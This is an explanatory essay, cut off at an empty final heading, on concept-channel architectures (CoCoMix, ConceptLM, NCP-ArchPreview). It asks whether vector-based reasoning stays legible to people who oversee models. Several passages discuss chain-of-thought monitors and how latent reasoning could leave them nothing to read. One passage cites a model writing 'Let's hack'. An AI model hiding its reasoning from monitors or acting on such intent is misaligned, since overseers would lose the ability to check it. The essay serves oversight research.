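# Continuous Concept Channels and the Legibility of Language Model Reasoning

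## What are concept channels, and what does it mean for reasoning to be legible?

A concept channel is a pathway added to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model continues a text one small piece at a time, and it does most of its work in vectors, long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. A concept channel lets the model predict a concept and pass it, as a vector, into its own later computation. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) present one such design from Meta, Continuous Concept Mixing (CoCoMix), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*. CoCoMix is mainly meant to help a model learn more from the same amount of training text, but they write that it also offers "a transparent way to guide the model's internal reasoning process", because a person can look at the predicted concept and change it.

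Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read that text for signs of bad intent. However, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that models which reason in continuous vectors "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts", in which case the overseer would have nothing to read.

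The two groups do not flatly contradict each other, because the designs that Korbak and colleagues cite move reasoning out of text, while CoCoMix adds vectors to a model that still produces text. But both kinds of design use continuous vectors that readers don't see by default, and whether the claim of transparency is correct depends on how the designs work and on what "transparent" means.

### How a language model computes

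A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a vector it learned for that token in training, so "bank" starts with the same vector whether the text concerns a river or a loan. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token position. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a summary of the token together with its context.

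Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets a position draw on the hidden states at earlier positions. At "bank", for example, the layer assigns a weight to every earlier token, perhaps a high one to "river", and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. The second part, a small neural network, then processes each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, reports that attention mostly moves and combines information across positions, while the small networks often transform it or retrieve stored facts. Both parts add their results to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so the vector after the last layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers added.

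The model uses the top hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Developers train the model on next-token prediction by showing it real text and adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. To generate text, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

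In an ordinary model, information moves upward through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones. It gets from a high layer back to a low one only when the model picks a token, which then enters at the bottom as input. Korbak and colleagues argue that any long enough chain of reasoning in such a model therefore has to pass through text at some point.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state

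A hidden state has no labels showing what its numbers represent, and Barez and colleagues report that single units often respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. To address this, researchers separately train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on hidden states from an existing model. The SAE learns to rewrite each hidden state as a short list of active features from a large dictionary.

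An encoder computes one score for every feature in the dictionary. The top-K step keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder holds one vector per feature; it multiplies the vector of each surviving feature by its score and adds up the results. Training brings this sum as close as possible to the hidden state that went in. If h is the hidden state, E the encoder and D the decoder, then:

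c = TopK(E(h)), ĥ = D(c), training loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

In an invented example, the hidden state at the word "bank" in "the river bank" has only four numbers, (2.1, 2.9, 1.0, 1.2), and K is 3.

| Feature | Score from the encoder | Score after top-K | Feature's vector in the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 2.0 | 2.0 | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| edge of land | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| noun | 1.0 | 1.0 | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
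| money | 0.4 | 0 | drops out |
| French | 0.1 | 0 | drops out |

The decoder's sum is (2.0, 3.0, 1.0, 1.0), which is close to the original. The SAE has turned four numbers with no obvious meaning into "water", "edge of land" and "noun", each with a strength, and has lost only a small remainder. Earlier SAEs kept the list short through a penalty in training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 study of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, found that fixing K directly gave a better reconstruction at the same sparsity.

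Real dictionaries are far larger. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which only around 100 are active at a time. After training, a person or a language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature and propose a name for it. Just under half of the Claude 3 Sonnet features seemed to have a meaning, but Claude itself did the interpreting, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable. He also notes that other bridges can activate the feature named for the Golden Gate Bridge. Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may be "non-causal or illusory". These doubts also apply to CoCoMix, which takes its concepts from an SAE.

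A few other tools will come up later. The logit lens shows which vocabulary words a middle layer's hidden state would produce if the model decoded it immediately. Steering means changing a model's output by raising or lowering an internal feature. When researchers raised the Golden Gate feature, for example, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from hidden states. Researchers often score probes and other detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

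A high probe score can establish that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) fed a model its own written analyses of computer code and trained probes to detect whether an analysis contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes reached average AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well.

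### Written reasoning, latent reasoning and concept channels

A written chain of thought is the reasoning that a model produces as ordinary text before its answer. If asked how many eggs are unbroken when three boxes hold twelve eggs each and five eggs are broken, a model might write "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31" and then answer 31. The written tokens, which anyone can read, go back into the model as input at its first layer, so they work as its memory.

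In a latent chain of thought, the model's intermediate reasoning consists of continuous vectors that it feeds back into itself without turning them into text. In the egg problem, a reader would see only the question and then 31. A well-known example is Coconut, from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), which uses the model's last hidden state directly as the next input. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) gives a common notation in which a model receives a question q, produces some reasoning r, and then produces an answer a from both. The reasoning r is a sequence of vocabulary tokens in a written chain of thought, and a set of M vectors with d numbers each in many latent methods.

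At each position, a CoCoMix model predicts SAE features, compresses them into one vector and inserts that vector among its hidden states. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptLM, which also has a concept channel but builds its own concept vocabulary instead of using an SAE's.

A latent chain of thought replaces written reasoning steps, so the model produces no text for them. A concept channel instead supplements next-token prediction, so the model can still write out its reasoning while the concept vectors influence which tokens it picks.

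Under this definition, a channel can carry concepts that people can't understand. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they say it need not have a natural human description.

### Legible, faithful and monitorable

Reasoning is legible if a human or automated reader can understand it as it stands. A stated reason is faithful if it matches what produced the answer. A model is monitorable if such a reader, called the monitor, can tell whether a given trace shows a specified behaviour. People often confuse these properties, but each can be present without the others.

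A reasoning trace can be readable but false. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an invented example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. A model is given a problem it cannot solve, along with a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 * 2, and writes that divine inspiration tells it the answer is 23. That sentence is easy to follow, but it misstates where the answer came from. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) allow for such cases in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which grades legibility from 0 to 4. Under their definition, a trace can count as legible even if its reasoning is confused or has little to do with the final output.

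A readable trace can also be wrong about its subject. In one case from Li and colleagues, a model wrote that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow, a common type of security flaw. The explanation was clear but mistaken, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. A jury of three language models, given the code and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis.

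Conversely, a trace can be faithful but illegible. Emmons and colleagues grade legibility separately from coverage, which is whether a trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A trace in a code or a foreign language can get the lowest grade for legibility and the highest for coverage if an expert who decodes it finds every step. If the model also relied on those steps, the trace is faithful but useless to an ordinary reader. The vectors of a latent chain of thought come close to this case. They are part of the computation, so they cannot misdescribe it, but a person who looks at them sees only numbers.

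Reasoning can be monitorable without being a full and honest account. METR gave models hard mathematics problems together with clues to the answers, and on the easier clues the models often failed to mention the clue in their written reasoning. A second model then read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without seeing the clue, and judged whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the first model had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. However, using a clue is only a stand-in for behaviour that would worry an overseer, and the result may not carry over to a model that is trying to hide something.

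Researchers disagree about whether to call such incomplete traces unfaithful, but a monitor can work without an answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that written reasoning frequently diverges from a model's real decision process. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that many of the studies behind this view conclude too much when they treat a model's failure to mention a hint as proof of unfaithfulness.

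A monitor is limited by its own competence. Li and colleagues count a behaviour as monitorable only for a given class of monitors, and only if those monitors beat a simple baseline on new cases. Their jury failed that test on the model they studied most closely. It assigned the right label 42% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have been right 53% of the time.

### Two senses of "interpretable"

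If a tool reveals that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a model, we still don't know whether the model is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", as Chalmers points out. Even if we knew the whole proposition, we wouldn't know whether the model held it as a goal, a belief or a supposition. He calls knowledge of a system's concepts "conceptual interpretability" and knowledge of its propositions and its attitudes to them "propositional interpretability".

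*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) draws a related distinction for simpler kinds of machine learning. A model is decomposable if each component can be analysed independently, and simulatable if a person can inspect the entire model and work out its output for a given input. Decomposability does not guarantee simulatability. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that even perfect descriptions of a neural network's parts fail to explain its overall behaviour if the analysis divides and recombines the network in the wrong way.

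The dispute over concept channels is partly about what counts as legible. When Tack and colleagues call CoCoMix transparent, they mean that it has labeled parts that people can turn up or down. Korbak and colleagues want to follow the reasoning. They give examples of phrases that monitors catch, such as "Let's hack", which state an intention and not just a topic. Chalmers calls written chains of thought "pre-interpreted" for this reason, though he adds that they are often unfaithful.

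Labelled parts can explain a lot about a model's output. Madsen and colleagues built a model, Steerling-8B, with a layer of concepts just before the output, so that one can split the score of each output token exactly into the contributions of individual concepts and a remainder. This is much more informative than a list of active labels. But it explains only one prediction at a time, and an overseer who wants to know what a model is planning over several hundred tokens would still have to work out how those predictions fit together.

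## How does Continuous Concept Mixing add concepts to a language model?

Continuous Concept Mixing (CoCoMix) gives a language model a second task during pretraining, the long first stage of training on next-token prediction. At every position, the model also predicts which concepts matter for the next token, and it can use that prediction to choose the token. Tack and colleagues added this task because they think a model trained on tokens alone needs a lot of text before it learns anything abstract, since many tokens are function words such as "the" and "a".

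Nobody has labelled billions of tokens with concepts by hand, so the labels come from GPT-2, a small existing OpenAI model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The method needs GPT-2 and its sparse autoencoder only to produce labels for training. Afterwards, the new model predicts concepts from its own hidden states.

### How GPT-2 supplies the labels

The SAE is an openly released one from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Its input is GPT-2's hidden state after the sixth of the model's twelve layers. It has a dictionary of 32,768 features and keeps the 32 highest-scoring ones at each position. CoCoMix treats every feature in the dictionary as a concept.

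A feature can be very active and still have little to do with what comes next. Take the text "She rowed to the bank and tied up the", where the next token is "boat". A feature for the definite article may well be active at the final "the", but it gives no help in choosing between "boat" and "horse". CoCoMix therefore ranks the features by an attribution score, which estimates how much each one affects the prediction of the true next token:

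aₜ = cₜᵖʳᵉ ⊙ ∇cₜ [ −log f_con(xₜ₊₁ | D(cₜ), h₁…hₜ₋₁) ]  (1)

Here t is the position in the text, and xₜ₊₁ is the true next token. The pre-activation, cₜᵖʳᵉ, is the list of scores that the SAE's encoder gives to all 32,768 features before the top-K step, and cₜ is the same list after that step. D is the SAE's decoder. f_con is GPT-2 from the seventh layer up. It takes the decoder's approximation of the hidden state at position t and GPT-2's earlier hidden states, h₁…hₜ₋₁, and computes the probability of xₜ₊₁. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is zero if GPT-2 was certain of the right token and grows as the probability falls. The gradient, ∇cₜ, lists the rate at which the loss would change if each feature's score rose. The sign ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the result, aₜ, holds one attribution score per feature.

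A feature's value times its slope roughly estimates how much the feature contributes to the loss. The estimate is rough because it assumes the slope stays the same from zero to the feature's value. Tack and colleagues multiply the slope by the feature's score from before the top-K step, so that a feature the SAE dropped can still rank highly if it would have helped.

This formula probably lacks a minus sign or an absolute value. A helpful feature lowers the loss, so its slope is negative, and multiplying that slope by a positive score gives a negative attribution. CoCoMix picks the features with the highest attribution, so following the formula literally would select the most harmful ones. That can't be the intention, since the preprint describes the selected concepts as useful.

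Equation 1 may also be different in the later version of the paper, which appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. An unsigned third-party summary of that version gives the equation with cₜ in place of cₜᵖʳᵉ. If the summary is right, a feature that the SAE dropped always gets a score of zero, so it could hardly ever become a label.

### How the new model predicts concepts and uses them

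Let I be the set of the K_attr features with the highest attribution at position t. The experiments use K_attr = 4, so each position in the training text has four concept labels out of 32,768 possible ones.

The new model has a prediction head, M, partway up its stack of layers. It sits after the fourth of eight layers in the smallest model and after the sixth of 24 in the two larger ones. The head multiplies the model's hidden state hₜ by a learned matrix, which gives zₜ = M(hₜ), a list with one score per concept. The loss for this task is:

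L_concept(aₜ) = (1 / K_attr) · Σ CE(zₜ, i), summed over every i in I  (2)

CE stands for cross-entropy, which works the same way as the loss for tokens. It converts the scores in zₜ into probabilities that add up to 1 across all the concepts, then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of concept i. Equation 2 averages this over the four labels. The loss can't reach zero because the labels' probabilities can't add up to more than 1. It is lowest when the head gives each label a probability of one quarter.

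The model then applies a top-K step of its own to zₜ and compresses the result into a single vector:

ĉₜ = W · TopK(zₜ) + b  (3)

This vector, ĉₜ, is the "continuous concept" in the method's name. W is a learned matrix with one column per concept, each as long as a hidden state, and b is a learned vector that the model adds every time. ĉₜ is therefore a weighted sum of the predicted concepts' columns, plus b. The parameter count in the preprint implies that this step keeps 32 concepts, the same number as in the SAE.

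Next the model places ĉₜ in the sequence directly after hₜ, as though it were one more token. The layers above the head receive h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂ and so on up to hₜ, ĉₜ, and attention in those layers can give a concept vector a different weight from the hidden state beside it. Training minimizes the two losses together:

Σ [ −log f(xₜ₊₁ | h₁…hₜ, ĉ₁…ĉₜ) + λ · L_concept(aₜ) ], summed from t = 1 to T − 1  (4)

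T is the number of tokens in the text, and the sum stops at T − 1 because the last token has no next token to predict. f is the part of the new model above the head. λ is the weight of the concept task, and at 0.1, next-token prediction remains the main objective.

Training on the next-token loss also adjusts M and W, because ĉₜ affects which token the model predicts. The scores in zₜ are therefore trained both to match GPT-2's labels and to be useful to the layers above. Tack and colleagues inspect and alter these same scores when they steer the model.

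### One position worked through

Suppose the dictionary has five concepts, K is 2 at every step, and a hidden state has three numbers. The example uses the rowing boat text at the final "the", and all the figures are invented. The slopes in the table are for the log-probability of "boat", which reverses the sign of equation 1, so a high attribution marks a helpful concept.

| Concept | SAE score before top-K | Does the SAE keep it? | Slope | Attribution | Label? |
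|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 2.0 | yes | 0.5 | 1.00 | yes |
| definite article | 1.8 | yes | 0.1 | 0.18 | no |
| transport | 0.9 | no | 0.9 | 0.81 | yes |
| sport | 0.6 | no | 0.2 | 0.12 | no |
| money | 0.3 | no | −0.6 | −0.18 | no |

The labels are "water" and "transport". If CoCoMix had used only the SAE scores, it would have picked "water" and "definite article". It picks "transport", which the SAE dropped, because raising that concept from 0 to 0.9 would add about 0.81 to the log-probability of "boat", more than doubling its probability. With the sign printed in the preprint, the labels would have been "money" and "sport".

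Now the new model, somewhere in the middle of its training, reads the same text and makes its own prediction.

| Concept | Score in zₜ | Probability | Score after top-K | Column of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 2.0 | 0.46 | 2.0 | (0.5, 0, 1) |
| definite article | 1.5 | 0.28 | 1.5 | (0, 1, −0.4) |
| transport | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0 | drops out |
| money | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0 | drops out |
| sport | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0 | drops out |

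The concept loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities for "water" (0.77) and "transport" (1.77), which is 1.27. With two labels, the lowest possible loss is 0.69. Training on this loss will raise the score for "transport" a good deal, raise the score for "water" slightly, and lower the other three.

If b is (0.1, 0, 0), the inserted vector is:

ĉₜ = 2.0 · (0.5, 0, 1) + 1.5 · (0, 1, −0.4) + (0.1, 0, 0) = (1.1, 1.5, 1.4)

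One of the two concepts in the sum is wrong. The model inserts its own prediction rather than the correct labels, during both training and use, so the layers above must learn to use a channel that contains mistakes. If the score for "transport" later rises above the score for "definite article", the "transport" column will replace the "definite article" column in the sum.

### What the method gains

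Tack and colleagues trained models with 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages they chose to match GPT-2's training text. They compared CoCoMix with ordinary next-token prediction and with knowledge distillation. Distillation also uses GPT-2, but through its output. It trains the new model to match GPT-2's probabilities for the next token as well as to predict the token itself.

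The baselines have slightly wider hidden states, so that all models of a given size have the same number of active parameters. In the smallest CoCoMix model, the prediction head accounts for about 17 million of the 69 million active parameters. But this count includes only the 32 columns of W used at a given position, so a CoCoMix model stores more parameters than its baseline.

The first results come from models trained on 20 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 14 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. The table averages perplexity over three text collections (OpenWebText, LAMBADA and WikiText-103) and accuracy over five multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning and simple science.

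| Size | Method | Perplexity on OpenWebText | Average perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69M | Next-token prediction | 25.3 | 61.8 | 42.7 |
| 69M | Distillation | 25.2 | 58.5 | 42.8 |
| 69M | CoCoMix | 24.7 | 58.2 | 42.9 |
| 386M | Next-token prediction | 16.3 | 24.2 | 46.8 |
| 386M | Distillation | 16.4 | 23.4 | 47.0 |
| 386M | CoCoMix | 15.9 | 21.4 | 47.5 |
| 1.38B | Next-token prediction | 14.3 | 18.6 | 48.7 |
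| 1.38B | Distillation | 14.2 | 18.5 | 49.1 |
| 1.38B | CoCoMix | 13.9 | 18.1 | 49.7 |

CoCoMix has the best average at every size, but the gains are small and uneven. Among the bigger models, the largest drop in average perplexity relative to distillation or ordinary training is from 24.2 to 21.4, at 386 million parameters. Most of that drop comes from LAMBADA, where perplexity fell from 26.3 to 19.3, while on OpenWebText it fell by only 0.4. At 1.38 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by one percentage point over ordinary training. More than half of that gain comes from WinoGrande alone, where the ordinary model scored 50.0%, the score expected from guessing between two options. On a few tests CoCoMix did slightly worse than ordinary training. The preprint gives one figure per model and no spread across repeated runs, so I wouldn't conclude much from differences of a few tenths.

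The comparison with distillation is more interesting because GPT-2 is smaller than two of the three models it helped train. At 1.38 billion parameters, copying GPT-2's probabilities barely helped, but using its concepts did help. The gap was clearer when Tack and colleagues trained the models on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical text unlike GPT-2's training data. Distillation fell behind ordinary training partway through, while CoCoMix stayed ahead. They attribute this to distillation passing on a weak teacher's errors along with its knowledge, whereas CoCoMix can ignore concepts that don't help. In the 386-million-parameter model, 5.8% of the columns of W had shrunk almost to zero, which means the model had largely stopped using around 1,900 concepts. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. They also tested only the plain form of distillation.

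In a longer training run of 200 billion tokens, the CoCoMix model with 1.38 billion parameters matched the ordinary model's final OpenWebText perplexity using 21.5% fewer tokens, a difference of about 43 billion.

### Fewer tokens, but more computation for each one

Using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily save computation, because each concept vector takes up a position in the sequence. The layers above the head therefore process 2,048 positions for a text of 1,024 tokens. In the largest model, 18 of the 24 layers are above the head, so each token takes 6 + 2 × 18 = 42 layer computations, compared with 24 in the ordinary model.

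The difference in total computation is somewhat smaller, because the ordinary model has wider layers and both models score the vocabulary only once per token. A rough count from the widths in the preprint suggests that CoCoMix uses 1.6 to 1.7 times as much computation per token, leaving out the extra computation for attention over a longer sequence. On that estimate, training with CoCoMix on 157 billion tokens takes around 30% more computation than ordinary training on 200 billion. CoCoMix would have needed about 40% fewer tokens than ordinary training to use the same amount of computation.

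CoCoMix adds proportionally less computation to smaller models. The head of the smallest one sits halfway up, and scoring the vocabulary makes up a larger part of its computation. According to the third-party summary of the ICLR paper by Tack and colleagues, training this model on 20 billion tokens took 3.37 × 10¹⁸ operations with CoCoMix and 2.88 × 10¹⁸ without it, a 17% increase. Also according to the summary, CoCoMix reached the ordinary model's final perplexity after 141 of 200 billion tokens and so used less computation in total. The summary doesn't give the size of that model. The largest model needed 157 billion tokens, so the 141 billion figure presumably belongs to a smaller one, for which the claim of less total computation could well be true.

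These totals also seem to leave out the labelling. Passing 20 billion tokens through GPT-2 takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token. That is more than the total given for the small CoCoMix model. A developer could reuse the labels for several models, and labelling would add little to the computation needed to train a very large model.

CoCoMix's extra computation may be worthwhile for a developer who is running out of good text, because the model learns more from each token. A developer who is short of chips could use the same computation to train an ordinary model for longer, and Tack and colleagues do not report how CoCoMix compares with that at the larger model sizes.

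### Which parts of the method matter

CoCoMix changes several things at once, so the gain could come from any of them. Tack and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace a single part, on the smallest model using 20 billion training tokens.

The researchers first tested the two halves of the method separately. Training the model to predict concepts without inserting them lowered perplexity modestly. Inserting vectors without training on concept labels had little effect, even though it adds parameters and doubles the number of positions. Combining the two worked far better than either alone. Extra room for computation therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the gain by itself.

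A comparison with pause tokens addresses the same worry. A pause token is a learned token with no text behind it that gives a model more computation before it has to predict something. Tack and colleagues inserted one for every token, at the layer where CoCoMix inserts its concept vector, and CoCoMix did better throughout. The third-party summary of their later paper gives final perplexities of 25.1 with pause tokens and 24.7 with CoCoMix. Ordinary training reached 25.3 at that size, so if the set-ups match, pause tokens alone account for about a third of the improvement. Unlike the preprint, the ICLR abstract doesn't list pause tokens among the methods that CoCoMix outperforms, but the summary suggests that the experiment is still in the paper.

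When labels were chosen by attribution score rather than by how active each feature was, the model reached the same perplexity with 17.5% fewer tokens. Attribution scores pick out the concepts relevant to GPT-2's prediction of one particular next token, so a concept that is plainly present in the text may not be among the four labels.

Another ablation added the concept vector ĉₜ to the hidden state, so that hₜ became hₜ + ĉₜ, instead of inserting it as a separate item. Both versions beat ordinary training, and insertion did better. Tack and colleagues think insertion helps because the model can distinguish the concept from the token. But insertion also lengthens the sequence, which addition does not, so it takes much more computation, and that may explain part of its advantage.

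Finally, they tested whether the model needs concepts. They replaced the linear head with a small two-layer network trained to reproduce GPT-2's entire hidden state, then compressed and inserted its output as before. They tried three ways of measuring the error, and performance dropped. They think a full hidden state contains a lot of noise, which the SAE helps filter out.

This is decent evidence that SAE features are better targets than raw hidden states. But the experiment also changes the task from choosing among categories to copying a vector, and it drops selection by attribution, so it can't show that the labels work because people can understand them. A finite list of categories that nobody can name might work just as well. Tack and colleagues suggest that future models could learn their concepts during pretraining, without an older model to supply them.

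## What changes when a model learns its own concept vocabulary?

CoCoMix's concept labels only cover features that GPT-2 happens to represent. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues removed this dependence with ConceptLM, which builds a concept vocabulary from its own hidden states during training. Each concept covers several tokens. The training task is called Next Concept Prediction (NCP). In September 2026, a team from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, including several of the same researchers, released a version with 8.9 billion parameters, described in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026).

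### From four tokens to one concept

The model's ordinary layers form two parts, a Token Encoder at the bottom and a Token Decoder at the top. The encoder produces one hidden state hₜ per token. The model then cuts the sequence into groups of k tokens and averages the hidden states in each group:

cₘ = (1/k) · Σ hₜ, summed over the k tokens in group m

Both models use k = 4, so the groups are tokens 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and so on, regardless of where phrases end. If every word were one token, "She rowed to the bank and tied up the boat" would start with the groups "She rowed to the" and "bank and tied up", neither of which is a concept in the everyday sense.

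The amount of processing before averaging also affects how abstract the average can be. NCP-ArchPreview averages hidden states that have passed through 16 layers. The GPT-2-style versions of ConceptLM average before the first layer, so a "concept" there combines four token vectors that don't yet contain any information from their context. When Liu and colleagues tried other depths in a 12-layer model, averaging three quarters of the way up gave the lowest mean perplexity, but accuracy hardly changed.

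### How small codebooks make a huge vocabulary

The model uses vector quantization to turn the averages, which are continuous vectors, into a finite vocabulary. It keeps a codebook, a list of learned vectors, and matches each average to the nearest entry. With a single codebook, a million concepts would require a million entries. Product quantization avoids this by cutting each vector into S segments and giving every segment its own codebook of N entries.

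Here is an invented example with k = 2, S = 2 and N = 3. The hidden states at "the" and "river" are (1.0, 0.2, 0.0, 2.0) and (0.6, 0.0, 0.4, 1.6), so their average is (0.8, 0.1, 0.2, 1.8).

| Codebook for the first two numbers | Codebook for the last two numbers |
|---|---|
| A1 = (1, 0) | B1 = (0, 2) |
| A2 = (0, 1) | B2 = (2, 0) |
| A3 = (−1, 0) | B3 = (1, 1) |

The nearest entries are A1 and B1, so the quantized concept is (1, 0, 0, 2). Any of the three A entries can be combined with any of the three B entries, so six stored vectors give 3 × 3 = 9 possible concepts. A third codebook of the same size would raise the number to 27. In general, S codebooks of N entries give N to the power S combinations.

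NCP-ArchPreview has 32 codebooks with 128 entries each. These 4,096 entries allow 128³², or about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷, combinations, while four tokens from its vocabulary of about 100,000 can form only about 10²⁰ sequences. Liu and colleagues make a similar comparison for ConceptLM and treat the extra capacity as an advantage. But a concept vocabulary this large doesn't force the model to group different wordings of one idea under the same code.

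### Why the model passes on a weighted average

A separate stack of layers, the Concept Module, reads the concepts so far and predicts the next one. For each segment s, it scores the N entries in that segment's codebook and converts the scores into weights π that add up to 1. The predicted segment is the weighted average of the entries e:

ĉₘˢ = Σ πₘₙˢ · eₙˢ, summed over n from 1 to N

The model joins the S predicted segments end to end to get the full vector, ĉₘ.

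The model averages vocabulary entries because picking only the top-scoring one would make training difficult. A small change in a score would usually leave the choice, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so the gradient would be zero. Occasionally, the choice would jump to another entry. With an average, every small change in a score moves the output a little, so the gradient can indicate how to change the scores to reduce the loss.

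Suppose the Concept Module has read "the river" and now predicts the concept for the next two tokens, "bank was". It gives the A entries weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the B entries weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

0.5 · (1, 0) + 0.4 · (0, 1) + 0.1 · (−1, 0) = (0.4, 0.4)

0.7 · (0, 2) + 0.2 · (2, 0) + 0.1 · (1, 1) = (0.5, 1.5)

The predicted concept is (0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 1.5). If the hidden states at "bank was" average (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 1.6), the squared error is 0.04. The best choice of one entry per codebook, A1 and B1, has an error of 0.66.

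The model adds ĉₘ to the hidden state at each of the k positions from which the decoder predicts the tokens of group m. Unlike CoCoMix, it doesn't lengthen the sequence. The first k − 1 positions get a vector of zeros, because no complete group comes before them.

The total loss has three parts:

L = L_NTP + α · L_NCP + β · L_VQ

L_NCP = average of ‖ĉₘ − sg(cₘ)‖², L_VQ = average of ‖sg(cₘ) − dₘ‖²

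L_NTP is the usual next-token loss, dₘ is the quantized version of cₘ, and α and β are weights. Training treats whatever is inside the stop-gradient, sg, as fixed, so L_VQ moves codebook entries towards the hidden states without changing them. ConceptLM's version weights the three parts equally and has an extra term in L_VQ.

L_NCP trains the model to predict the continuous average cₘ rather than the code dₘ. The model mixes codebook entries so that the result is close to cₘ, and it never has to predict which code comes next. The code dₘ appears only in L_VQ, and the decoder never receives it.

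### How much the concepts help

NCP-ArchPreview is based on the design of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and was trained on the same 5.73 trillion tokens. It reached OLMo-3-7B's final loss after 51.3% of those tokens. Both models were then trained in a second stage on about 100 billion tokens of different data. The average in the table covers 26 benchmarks, and GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems.

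| Stage | Test | OLMo-3-7B | NCP-ArchPreview | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5.73T tokens | Average | 46.59 | 49.04 | +2.45 |
| After 5.73T tokens | GSM8K | 39.27 | 45.26 | +5.99 |
| After the second stage | Average | 56.98 | 57.57 | +0.59 |
| After the second stage | GSM8K | 79.68 | 83.02 | +3.34 |

Most of the average advantage disappeared in the second stage, and the new model fell slightly behind on code. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* attributes the weak code results to the small share of code in the second-stage data.

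These comparisons compare a model with 8.9 billion parameters to one with about 7 billion. The difference in computation is much smaller, because the Concept Module's eight layers run only once every four tokens and so use about as much computation as two ordinary layers. NCP-ArchPreview therefore has as many parameters as a 40-layer model but uses about as much computation as a 34-layer one. OLMo-3-7B has 32 layers.

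The team also trained ordinary models with 34 and 40 layers as controls, but only for the first 200 billion tokens, about 3.5% of the full run. NCP-ArchPreview clearly beat the 34-layer model, which used the same amount of computation, but did slightly worse than the 40-layer model, which had the same number of parameters and needed more computation. This suggests the design uses computation well, at least early in training. These models shared a training recipe, so comparing them is more informative than comparing the full run with OLMo-3-7B. That comparison may also reflect a difference in optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, because the team used Muon for most of the weights while OLMo-3-7B probably used the more common AdamW.

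Part of NCP-ArchPreview's gain comes not from concepts but from extra connections that let layers draw on the outputs of many earlier layers. In a model of about 1 billion parameters, these connections lowered the loss by 0.032. At 3 billion, the concept model's average loss over training was only 0.010 lower than that of an ordinary model with the same kind of connections, for almost the same computation. The two figures come from different model sizes and ways of averaging, so they don't give an exact split, but they suggest that the connections account for much of the improvement.

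The vocabulary's own contribution is harder to detect. Liu and colleagues compared ConceptLM with ContextLM, an earlier model from their lab that also has concept-level layers but no codebook. At 1.5 billion parameters, ConceptLM averaged 45.1% on nine tests, ContextLM 45.0%, and the ordinary model 43.9%. ContextLM's average perplexity was slightly better at that size, but ConceptLM's was better at the smaller sizes. When they kept ConceptLM's layers but removed both concept losses, average accuracy fell from 40.3% to 39.6%, while perplexity on OpenWebText stayed at 12.64. Accuracy stayed between 40.0% and 40.4% as the size of each codebook varied from 8 to 256 entries.

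The layers that process a shortened sequence therefore seem to contribute more to performance than the codes do. A developer who only wants performance could probably drop the codebook and pass on unconstrained vectors with little loss.

### What a reader could learn from the codes

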